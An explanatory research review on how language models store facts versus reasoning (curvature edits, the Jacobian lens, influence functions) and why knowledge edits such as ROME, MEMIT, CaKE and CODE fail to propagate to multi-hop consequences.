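| TriviaQA | Facts from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| PopQA | Facts from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74 |
| TriviaQA with a source text | Facts in the prompt | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
| OpenBookQA with the relevant fact | Facts in the prompt | 88.8 | 89.4 | 101 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| Multistep arithmetic | Calculation | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40 |
| Boolean expressions | Logic | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |
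| Logical deduction, five objects | Logic | 40.4 | 40.4 | 100 |
| Causal judgement | Judging causes in a story | 60.4 | 56.7 | 94 |

After the edit, accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 13.2 points when the model had to answer from memory, but by only 4.0 points when the prompt included a source. The edit therefore mainly damaged the model's ability to recall facts from its weights, and did much less harm to its ability to understand a question and phrase an answer.

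The causal judgement result is harder to interpret. The model went from 113 correct answers out of 187 to 106, a difference that could easily be noise. But the questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50 percent. The model kept 94 percent of its raw score but lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. The model is also given a story and has to judge who or what caused an outcome in it, so the task doesn't test whether the model has stored an explanation.

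### Why arithmetic falls with facts

The edit damaged arithmetic more than trivia, even though arithmetic seems like a form of reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote exactly the same steps as the original and correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. Its only error was in adding them, which gave 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics questions also fell, from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26 percent.

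Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model of this size may have memorized many sums as separate facts, much as people memorize multiplication tables. Or it may have a real procedure for calculating that uses directions few other tasks need. Such a procedure would look flat on average even if it were sophisticated. The research they cite supports both possibilities. Nikankin and colleagues describe arithmetic in language models as a collection of heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark find that the models add numbers using trigonometry.

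Curvature can't distinguish these explanations because it measures how widely the model uses a direction, not whether the direction holds a fact or a procedure. The results for different kinds of facts support this reading. Merullo and colleagues tested the 26 factual relations that Hernandez and colleagues collected for linear decoding. Accuracy on a country's largest city hardly changed, while accuracy on company CEOs fell by 78 percent of its original value. Relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in text generally kept more of their accuracy, although the ordering follows frequency only roughly.

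The edit may therefore separate common knowledge from rare knowledge as much as it separates reasoning from facts. If so, it could preserve an explanation relevant to many texts, such as why metals corrode, but remove knowledge of an obscure disease's mechanism along with facts about CEOs. The widely and narrowly used directions are also in the same matrices of the same three layers, so the edit does not separate one region of the network from another.

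### Reading unspoken steps

The curvature edit can't show which steps a model takes to answer a question. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for these steps in the activations of Anthropic's Claude models, using a new tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

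Several earlier studies converted activations directly into vocabulary scores, a technique called the logit lens. Early layers represent information differently from the last one, so the Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix $J_\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\, t,\, t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

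The derivative describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final activation at position $t'$, which is either $t$ or later. The output matrix $W_U$ then converts the result into a score for each token. Averaging over 1,000 ordinary texts keeps the effects that hold in many contexts. Hernandez and colleagues had also averaged such derivatives, but for one relation at a time.

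*J-Space* (2026), an explainer with a small reproduction, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. When the prompt mentioned the animal that spins webs, the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, and then body parts such as "legs" ranked first.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in this scheme, a row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions can together span the entire residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of vectors that a few of these directions can produce:

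$$h_J = \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

They usually set $k$ to no more than 25, because about that many directions are meaningfully active at once. Despite its name, the J-space is not a separate compartment or a subspace in the usual mathematical sense. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. It carries useful content from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the layers.

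### Swapping an intermediate step

To answer "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider first. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" with the lens and exchanged it for "ant". If $V$ contains the two directions as columns, the exchange is

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and none of "ant", it contains none of "spider" and 3 units of "ant" afterwards, and everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered 6 instead of 8.

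Across 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the answer matching the new intermediate step 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens could also follow longer calculations. As Opus 4.5 worked out $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, 21, 42 and 49 topped the readout in successively later layers.

To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation, which these swaps don't show, Gurnee and colleagues estimated each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it with different clues. They split the result into a part inside the J-space, with about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of 90 questions, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they also held the relevant J-space values fixed, the success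 rate for the remainder dropped to 6 percent, so most of its effect had come from later layers writing the new concept into the J-space.

A model may also use the same information in two ways, only one of which depends on the J-space. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

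### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more broadly in Sonnet 4.5. At each position across a range of layers, they removed the ten most active token directions, except any that matched the model's ten most likely outputs. Under the strongest suppression, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

Even the heaviest version barely affected several of the 14 tasks they tested: multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding an answer in a given passage (SQuAD), picking the odd one out, classifying sentiment and judging whether sentences were grammatical. But performance fell well below that of the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5 on the two-hop questions, TriviaQA, analogies, translation, summarization, sonnet writing and decoding a simple cipher.

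Both sides of this division involve recall, so it doesn't separate facts from reasoning. MMLU tests a lot of factual knowledge, but the model chooses from a list, whereas in TriviaQA it has to produce the answer. Trivia questions also often describe a person or place without naming it, so the model may have to identify it internally before answering. Another possible explanation is that the ablation deleted the answers themselves. It spared the most likely outputs, but an answer recalled several words before it was needed might not have been among them.

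Suppressing the J-space also affects a different set of tasks from the curvature edit. The curvature edit damaged TriviaQA and left logical deduction intact, while suppressing the J-space damaged both TriviaQA and two-hop reasoning. On GSM8K, OLMo lost a third of its score after the curvature edit, even though it could write out its steps. In Sonnet, writing out the steps made performance on the same benchmark much more robust to the loss of the J-space. Written steps can replace intermediate results that a model would otherwise hold in its activations, but the model still needs the weights that do the arithmetic. The comparison is only suggestive because it involves two different models.

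Gurnee and colleagues came closest to identifying physical parts of the network when they looked for attention heads that relay J-space content between positions. When they disabled the top 1 percent of heads in the relevant layers, the model could report a concept they had inserted into its activations in 9 percent of trials, down from 54 percent. Its likeliest next token in ordinary text changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent when they disabled random heads. These heads seem to matter for making information available, but the experiment doesn't show where the information was stored.

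### Objections to the J-space results

Anthropic asked interpretability researcher Neel Nanda to review the work publicly. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps and that the Jacobian lens gives useful access to it, but regards the J-space as an approximation to that memory and considers a simpler explanation for some of the swaps.

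Consider a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might represent Paris as France plus a general "capital city" direction $c$, and Beijing as China plus the same direction. Then

$$v_{\text{Paris}} \approx v_{\text{France}} + c, \quad v_{\text{Beijing}} \approx v_{\text{China}} + c \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\text{China}} - v_{\text{France}} \approx v_{\text{Beijing}} - v_{\text{Paris}}$$

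so swapping the countries would have the same effect as swapping the capitals. The answer would change even if the model had never found France and then looked up its capital.

Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by comparing the two kinds of swap at different depths. The simpler explanation predicts that both should work at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. Nanda finds this convincing for Claude. But when Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer consistently worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda thinks this is because the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris. The multilingual experiments replicated, but the arithmetic and poetry experiments did not, possibly because of experimental error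 or because Qwen is a weaker model.

Nanda also warns that interventions with the lens are noisy. Removing a direction may delete only part of a concept, so the model may still perform a task because the ablation was incomplete. A LessWrong commenter on *A Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's summary of the work, similarly objects that the tasks that fail may be those whose intermediate steps correspond to single tokens, while the other tasks may use representations the lens cannot find or may have backups.

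Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is restricted to single tokens and tried an extension that finds directions for longer words. With it, they could replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven and change the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which they could not do with the original lens. The extension can therefore find some of the missing concepts, but the 14-task ablation used the original lens, so the objection still applies to the tasks the model could do after the ablation.

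Explanations are also difficult to study this way because a readout is only a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that the concepts are present but not how the model relates them. Like a list of triples, a readout of "iron", "water" and "oxygen" would leave out how the causes combine.

### Shared procedures in the training data

A model might also learn facts and reasoning from different kinds of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced the answers of two Cohere Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

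The exact way to measure a document's influence would be to train the model again without it. Influence functions estimate the result from gradients instead. For a document $x$, the influence on an answer is

$$I_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x, \theta)$$

where $f$ is the log-probability of the answer and $L(x, \theta)$ is the loss on the document. The last gradient determines how training on the document would move the weights, and the first determines how that move would affect the answer. Between them is the inverse of the Hessian, which Ruis and colleagues approximated with a refinement of K-FAC. In the simplest case, it divides each weight's contribution by its curvature. A single document can therefore have a large influence along flat directions, where the rest of the training data does little to hold the weights in place.

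The study used 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The smaller model's reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic and the slope of a line through two points, while the larger model's covered slopes and linear equations. A document's influence on one slope question strongly predicted its influence on other slope questions with different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Questions that looked like the reasoning ones but needed no reasoning mostly showed no correlation either, so shared wording can't explain the whole effect, although the formatting of the steps seems to account for some of it.

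The influential documents also differed in content. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents.

| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55 | 7.4 |
| 35 billion parameters | 30 | 0 |

For 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one, the top 100 documents instead included explanations of the method, in mathematics or in code. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of the sample found documents containing steps of the calculation, such as $7 - 4 = 3$, but these documents were not among the 500 most influential.

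Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many related documents instead of retrieving solutions. They also consider that reasoning could instead depend on documents so rare that their sample missed them, since its 2.5 billion tokens are a small part of the training data. They think this is unlikely because the documents they did find were clearly relevant and had similar effects across questions.

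Individual documents generally had less influence on reasoning than on facts, relative to the amount of information in the answer. But in the larger model, the top documents supplied a greater share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. This fits Ruis and colleagues' account less well, because we would not expect it if the model drew evenly on a broad set of documents, though they say it could be noise. The method also covers only MLP weights and treats attention as fixed, so it could underestimate the influence of training data on reasoning that relies on attention.

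Merullo and colleagues found that arithmetic depended on narrowly used weights in OLMo, while Ruis and colleagues found that it depended on widely shared documents in the Command R models. The sheep problem suggests how these seemingly contradictory results could both be true. Deciding what to multiply and add is a general procedure, but adding 20, 80 and 160 to get 260 may need much more specialized weights. Ruis and colleagues measured influence over the whole written solution, so documents that teach the procedure could have the most influence even if the individual sums depended on something else.

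### From reasoning to causal knowledge

Calculating a slope and following a logical rule are both reasoning, but neither requires knowing why something happens in the world. Under each division, answering causal questions could depend on the parts used for recall, the parts used for reasoning, or both. The three methods examine different things, and none measures where a model stores an explanation.

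The curvature edit is the only one of the three that changes weights. If the edited OLMo model wrongly answered that iron rusts in damp nitrogen, it might have lost the fact that rusting needs oxygen but still be able to reason from it. Researchers could check by adding that fact to the prompt, as in the open-book version of TriviaQA. If the model then answered correctly, the edit had damaged recall. That result still would not show where the original explanation was stored, because the edit removes directions shared by many kinds of rare knowledge.

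With the Jacobian lens, researchers could look for "oxygen" while Claude processes a question about the rusting nail, then swap it for "nitrogen" and see whether the answer changes. A change would show that the model uses oxygen as an intermediate step. It wouldn't show which earlier layers supplied the word, or whether the model represents the reaction or only retrieves a single association between rust and oxygen.

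Influence functions could identify the documents that taught a model about corrosion. Two models can learn from the same documents and still store what they learn in different places, so a list of documents does not give a location. The scores do contain some information about location before researchers add them up. Because the approximation treats layers as independent, a document's total influence is a sum of contributions from each layer:

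$$I_f(x) = \sum_\ell I_f^{(\ell)}(x)$$

Comparing these contributions for matched questions about rust and the Louvre would show whether the relevant documents influence the answers through different layers. The comparison would still leave out attention, and the layers where a document most influences an answer may not be the layers that store the explanation.

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) connects training data to location in the network more directly. It trains transformers on data from explicit algorithms, then looks for the useful structures this creates. A similar study of causal knowledge could train small models on an invented chemistry, presenting some reactions only as separate facts and explaining others by a common mechanism. Researchers would then know in advance which answers should fail together when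 they disable the relevant weights.

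## Why do edits to one fact fail to reach its consequences?

Suppose an engineer uses ROME to change the Eiffel Tower's location in a language model from Paris to Rome. The model's answers about the tower's country should then change to Italy, the nearby river should change from the Seine to the Tiber, and directions from the Louvre should include a flight or a long train journey. The edit should not affect answers about what the tower is made of, where the Louvre is, or which currency visitors use, since France and Italy both use the euro.

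After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a model that correctly answers questions about the consequences is using the edited fact as a premise. If it only says "Rome" when asked where the tower is, the edit has changed that answer but not the model's related knowledge.

### Tests of ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, treated a model's knowledge as a set of triples. The ripple effects of an edit are the other triples the model would have to add, change or delete to describe the world after the edit. Some edits have many more ripple effects than others. An edit that moved Rome to France would also change the Colosseum's country and the language people speak in Rome, while one that gave the musician Prince another sibling would change much less.

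The RippleEdits benchmark covers facts within two steps of the edited one. The table applies the first five of the benchmark's six tests to the Eiffel Tower, but not the sixth, which needs a relation with several correct answers.

| Test | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow by a rule | The tower is in Italy |
| Compositionality I | The edit combined with a fact about the new object | The river in the tower's city is the Tiber |
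| Compositionality II | The edited fact reached from another subject | The tallest structure by Gustave Eiffel's company is in Rome |
| Subject aliasing | Other names for the subject | "La Dame de Fer" is in Rome |
| Relation specificity | Unaffected facts about the subject | The tower is made of iron |
| Preservation | Existing answers when an edit adds one | Prince's other siblings are still his siblings |

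Cohen and colleagues tested 2,000 facts that had recently entered Wikidata and 2,000 invented ones. They counted only edits that worked and test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and a third editor, MEND, averaged only 38 to 66 percent on these questions, depending on the model and the type of fact. All three did well when a question used another name for the subject. In GPT-2, ROME scored 27 percent on logical generalization and 38 percent on each of the two compositional tests. It also scored 38 percent on relation specificity, which means it damaged most of the facts that should have stayed the same.

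In GPT-J, ROME scored 54 percent on logical generalization for randomly chosen subjects but 6 percent for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects have more facts connected to them.

The best method put the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that", and left the weights unchanged. It beat the weight-editing method ROME by more than 10 points in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. As with written reasoning, having "Rome" in the text makes it available from the first layer.

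*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on questions that need two to four facts. In one item, two edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The question is where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The answer should change from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing.

The test includes only chains whose original facts GPT-J could recall one at a time, and a question counts as correct if the model answers any of its three wordings correctly. The table gives the results for GPT-J in percent. The unedited model is scored against the original answers.

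| Method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop, immediate answer | Multi-hop, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

Having the model write out its reasoning steps should get around the problem of layer order. Doing so more than doubled ROME's score but left it at half that of the unedited model, so layer order can't be the only obstacle.

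### Corrections to MQuAKE

Some of the benchmark's questions were faulty. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQuAKE-Remastered*, audited the 3,000 cases that most studies use and found that many contradict each other. For example, one case makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while another relies on his real citizenship. When researchers apply all the edits together, these contradictions make the expected answer wrong in 998 cases.

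The results in the table avoid this problem because they come from editing one case at a time. But the audit also found 672 cases in which all three wordings leave out part of the chain. In one case, the question should be about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer but is only about Mohler's own religion. A model could answer this correctly before an edit to his employer and be marked wrong afterwards, even though the question doesn't mention an employer.

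If all 672 cases had counted as right before editing and wrong afterwards, they would account for 22 of the 33 points that GPT-J lost with ROME. The remaining 11 points would still be a large drop from a score of 40.5. The faulty questions probably had a much smaller effect than in this worst case.

The data errors matter more for methods that work well. With 1,000 edited cases, correcting the data raised the score of GWalk, which stores edits in a graph outside the model, from 36 to 57 percent, while the score of a weaker method, MeLLo, hardly changed. Researchers still use both benchmarks to test whether edits spread, according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

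### When the second hop misses the edit

A ROME edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome takes effect only when the edited layer receives the key for the Eiffel Tower. The question "Which river runs through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?" contains the tower's name, so the edited layer can supply Rome, and later layers can then retrieve the Tiber.

Editing the Eiffel Tower's location in one layer may not change the model's answer to "In which city is the tallest structure by Gustave Eiffel's company?" The model must first identify the Eiffel Tower, and the edited layer may already have run by then. It would have to look up the city in later layers, which the edit did not change.

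*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by applying ROME at different depths of GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The researchers edited the first fact in 240 two-hop questions and the second fact in 359 others, and required the model to answer immediately. The "direct" columns show accuracy on a rephrased question about the edited fact alone.

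| Edited layers | First fact, direct | First fact, two-hop | Second fact, direct | Second fact, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

Early edits worked better for the first hop and late edits for the second, as the explanation predicts. Late edits often failed even on direct questions, so the raw scores understate their advantage on the second hop. As a share of accuracy on direct questions, two-hop accuracy for the second fact rose from about 5 percent at layer 5 to 36 percent at layer 20.

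Edits to late layers fail on direct questions because the keys there depend more on a prompt's wording. The average cosine similarity between the keys for two phrasings of the same prompt fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

Writing the fact into six layers helped considerably with the second hop but damaged the model's other outputs. On CounterFact, the share of related subjects that kept their original answers fell from 76 percent with one early edit to 17 percent with six, and the model's text became repetitive. Some questions may require a fact to be stored in several places, but six separate ROME edits are a poor way to do that.

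Editing even the best single layer gave only 28 percent accuracy for the first hop. One reason is that the edit was too strong, so the model often gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one. For example, it might answer "Rome" when asked which river runs through the tower's city. He et al. removed the intermediate answer from the model's options and counted how many more questions it got right. After an edit at layer 5, the intermediate answer had been blocking 30 percent of the correct answers, compared with 3 percent in the unedited model.

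*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* offers a more general explanation that doesn't depend on the order of the layers. Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of two facts with respect to the weights. A small training step of size $\eta$ that makes fact $a$ more likely changes fact $b$ by

$$\Delta \log P(b) \approx \eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$$

If the gradients for the two facts are perpendicular, learning that the tower is in Rome doesn't help the model answer the question about the Tiber, however closely the facts are logically connected. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that edits spread better between facts whose gradients were more similar. Gradient similarity can therefore help identify which facts share weights in a useful way, but it doesn't explain why they do.

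### Training a model to use the new fact

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) built an editing method around the two-hop mechanism. They first tested the mechanism in unedited models by replacing the bridge entity at the last position. For example, if a question asks for the currency of the Eiffel Tower's country, replacing France with China should change the answer to the renminbi. These replacements worked 85 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 97 percent in Qwen2.5 7B.

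Yao and colleagues then looked at questions the models got wrong despite having learned both facts. In one group, the bridge had reached the last position but didn't trigger the second lookup. In another, the bridge rarely reached the last position. They could detect it there for 18 percent of these questions in Llama, compared with 68 percent of the questions the model answered correctly.

On this account, editors that change only early layers fail when the model uses the edited fact for a second hop. Editors that change only late layers can fail when the model uses the fact for the first hop, because it may complete that hop before the edit takes effect.

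CaKE, short for Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing, therefore trains the model on tasks that require the new fact at different stages. For the Eiffel Tower, the training data would contain three kinds of text:

- Plain statements that the tower is in Rome, in several wordings.
- Questions that identify the tower indirectly. A red label marks the Colosseum, a green label marks the Eiffel Tower, and the model must name the city of the landmark with the green label.
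- Questions that use the city for a further step. A guidebook covers Rome on page 6 and Vienna on page 72, and the model must give the page for the Eiffel Tower's city.

The labels and page numbers are arbitrary, so the training data doesn't reveal the answers to the benchmark's questions. CaKE then uses LoRA to finetune small matrices added to every layer. The table shows percent accuracy on a revised version of MQuAKE.

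| Method | Llama 3 8B, single facts | Llama 3 8B, multi-hop | Qwen2.5 7B, single facts | Qwen2.5 7B, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.4 | 15.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| MEMIT | 74.0 | 10.0 | 83.4 | 9.6 |
| LoRA on plain statements | 64.7 | 24.6 | 36.5 | 25.9 |
| IFMET | 75.3 | 36.5 | 84.6 | 24.5 |
| CaKE | 90.1 | 57.1 | 90.3 | 63.1 |

IFMET, the method from *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024), adds a second edit in later layers. It outperformed the editors that change only early layers, which supports the diagnosis.

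CaKE's own results are harder to interpret because it differs from plain LoRA in the amount and variety of its training data, as well as in using the new fact at different stages. Training on the same number of puzzles about unrelated facts could show how much of the gain comes from practice at answering indirect questions. Plain LoRA also did much better in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than in smaller models, scoring 50 percent to CaKE's 63, so larger models may need less of this help.

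CaKE trains the whole network to use the new fact, rather than trying to confine it to a few layers. Its success suggests that an editor can make a fact more useful this way without first finding where the model stores it.

### Old facts that survive the edit

If an edit doesn't take effect in a second hop, the model can use the old fact only if it still stores it. He and colleagues found the original answer among the ten most likely tokens after 46 percent of edits. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *KELE* that leftover knowledge of this kind makes edited models return to their original answers in multi-hop questions.

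Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tried to recover the old facts directly. They took matrices that ROME or MEMIT had edited and looked for a small set of entries that they could set to zero to undo the edit. If $\hat W$ is an edited matrix, the model uses

$$\hat W \odot K, \qquad K_{ab} \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. They trained one mask $K$ on 3,000 different edits to make the old answer more likely than the new one, with penalties for removing too many weights or changing the model's other behaviour. Then they applied the same mask to 1,700 edits it had not seen.

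| Editor and model | Weights removed (%) | Old answer preferred again (%) | Same top word as the original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

The mask contains no information about any particular test fact, so the old answers can't have come from it. The model must still have contained enough of each fact to produce the answer once the edit was weakened. This fits the evidence for several routes through the layers, since an edit to one matrix doesn't change any copies elsewhere.

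Holmov and colleagues argue that edits work by drawing excessive attention to the new answer. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited layer's contribution to the answer's score from 0.13 to 4.55. The contributions of later attention layers also rose sharply, while those of later MLP layers stayed much the same. But an attention head that copies a stronger signal will contribute more even if it attends no more than usual. The measurements show that attention passes on the new answer, but show less clearly whether the amount of attention is the cause.

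The shared weights seem important to editing. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place during ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent.

They also conclude that surviving facts explain why edits don't spread, but this can be only part of the explanation. When Cohen and colleagues sampled ROME's failures, the model had given the old answer in only 21 to 27 percent of them. More often, its output was another wrong answer or a statement that the answer was unknown. An edit can therefore leave the old fact in place and still disrupt how the model uses it.

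### Stating the new fact and then denying it

In a longer answer, an edited model may state both the old fact and the new one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, describe an edited Llama 3.1 8B that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then contradicts itself and says it is in Paris. They call this self-refutation and count it only if the model asserts the new fact, then explicitly denies it and doesn't return to it. Another language model judges the answers.

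They asked ordinary questions and also used a harder test, in which they offered the model both the old and the new answer and told it to describe the subject too. An edit counted as self-refuting if this happened in any of the model's answers. With the harder test included, the rate in Llama reached 47 percent for one finetuning method and was close to 30 percent for AlphaEdit, a later relative of MEMIT. These rates exclude edits that the model never stated, so they cover only edits that looked successful.

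To test whether damage from editing was the cause, Li and colleagues forced an unedited Qwen2.5 7B to begin its answer with the new fact. For the tower, the answer would begin "The answer is Rome". The rest of the model's answer contradicted the new fact 95.6 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues treat this as an ideal version of a conventional edit, because the model always states the new fact and its weights are undamaged. But a model that has learned the tower is in Paris should correct a false statement inserted into its answer. The result shows that, as expected, changing the first few words doesn't change what the model knows. Most edited Qwen models denied the new fact in only 26 to 31 percent of cases on two-hop items, so real edits apparently do more than force the opening words.

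Li and colleagues also had another language model write a short news article for each edit, explaining how the change came about. In their example, a diplomatic agreement leads engineers to dismantle the tower and move it to Rome. With the article in the prompt, the unedited model's rate of denial fell from 95.6 to 6.6 percent.

### Learning from the story

A story in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so Li and colleagues developed a training method called CODE to build the story's effect into them. It uses two copies of the original model, a teacher and a student. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, is given the question and the story, while the student is given only the question.

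In the first stage, the teacher writes several lines of reasoning for each question. CODE selects the one that makes the new answer most likely and finetunes the student on it. In the second stage, the student writes its own answers, and training moves its prediction for each next token closer to the teacher's. If $q$ is the question, $N$ the story and $y$ the student's text, the second stage minimizes

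$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid q, N, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's distribution $\pi_\theta$ is from the teacher's. Because the student practises on its own text, it also learns what to do after it has mentioned Paris. The table shows results for two-hop items, in percent.

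| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, multi-hop | Llama 3.1 8B, denials | Qwen2.5 7B, multi-hop | Qwen2.5 7B, denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 10.3 | 24.2 | 31.3 | 29.4 |
| CODE without the story | 14.8 | 22.7 | 62.0 | 54.4 |
| CODE | 67.0 | 6.5 | 75.3 | 5.8 |
| CaKE | 69.3 | 14.3 | 87.8 | 28.6 |
| CODE with multi-hop training data | 79.3 | 3.2 | 77.3 | 2.2 |

CODE reduced denials in both models. Qwen still answered more multi-hop questions correctly when edited with CaKE than with CODE, even though it denied more of the edits, so denying an edit and failing to answer multi-hop questions about it are at least partly separate problems. Because the models in this experiment wrote out their reasoning, high multi-hop scores show that they could use the new fact in written steps, but not whether the fact reaches a second hop inside the network.

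The methods also differed in side effects. After 90 simultaneous edits, Qwen's score on general exam questions was almost unchanged with CODE but fell from 72 to 39 percent with CaKE. Yao and colleagues had reported almost no loss with CaKE in their tests, so the damage may depend on the number of edits or the training settings.

### Does the story change what the model knows about causes?

The story contains much more than a cause. Li and colleagues instructed the story's author to present the new answer as the current reality and the old one as obsolete. The model may stop contradicting the new answer because the story repeats it, whatever reason the story gives. Testing CODE without the story is only a partial control, because it removes everything else in the story along with the explanation. A better control would use a story of the same length that reports that the tower is in Rome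 but gives no reason, or an irrelevant one.

An article that appears only in the prompt can't change the model's stored knowledge. The model may treat the article as news, or it may answer as it would about a novel, placing the tower in Rome only for that conversation, and either would reduce denials.

Training with CODE does change the weights, and Li and colleagues checked whether the models had learned the explanation by adding "Why?" to the questions. The models gave the intended reason for 66 to 87 percent of the successful invented edits and for more than 91 percent of real changes. But a model could also learn the plot of a novel this well. (Synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that assume a claim is true, raises the same doubt.)

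Questions that the story doesn't answer would be more informative. If engineers moved the tower, the Champ de Mars should have an empty space, and a plan for a day in Paris should leave the tower out. Photographs from 1950 should still show it in Paris. A model has learned something closer to a fiction if it places the tower in Rome when asked where it is, but still recommends it to visitors in Paris.

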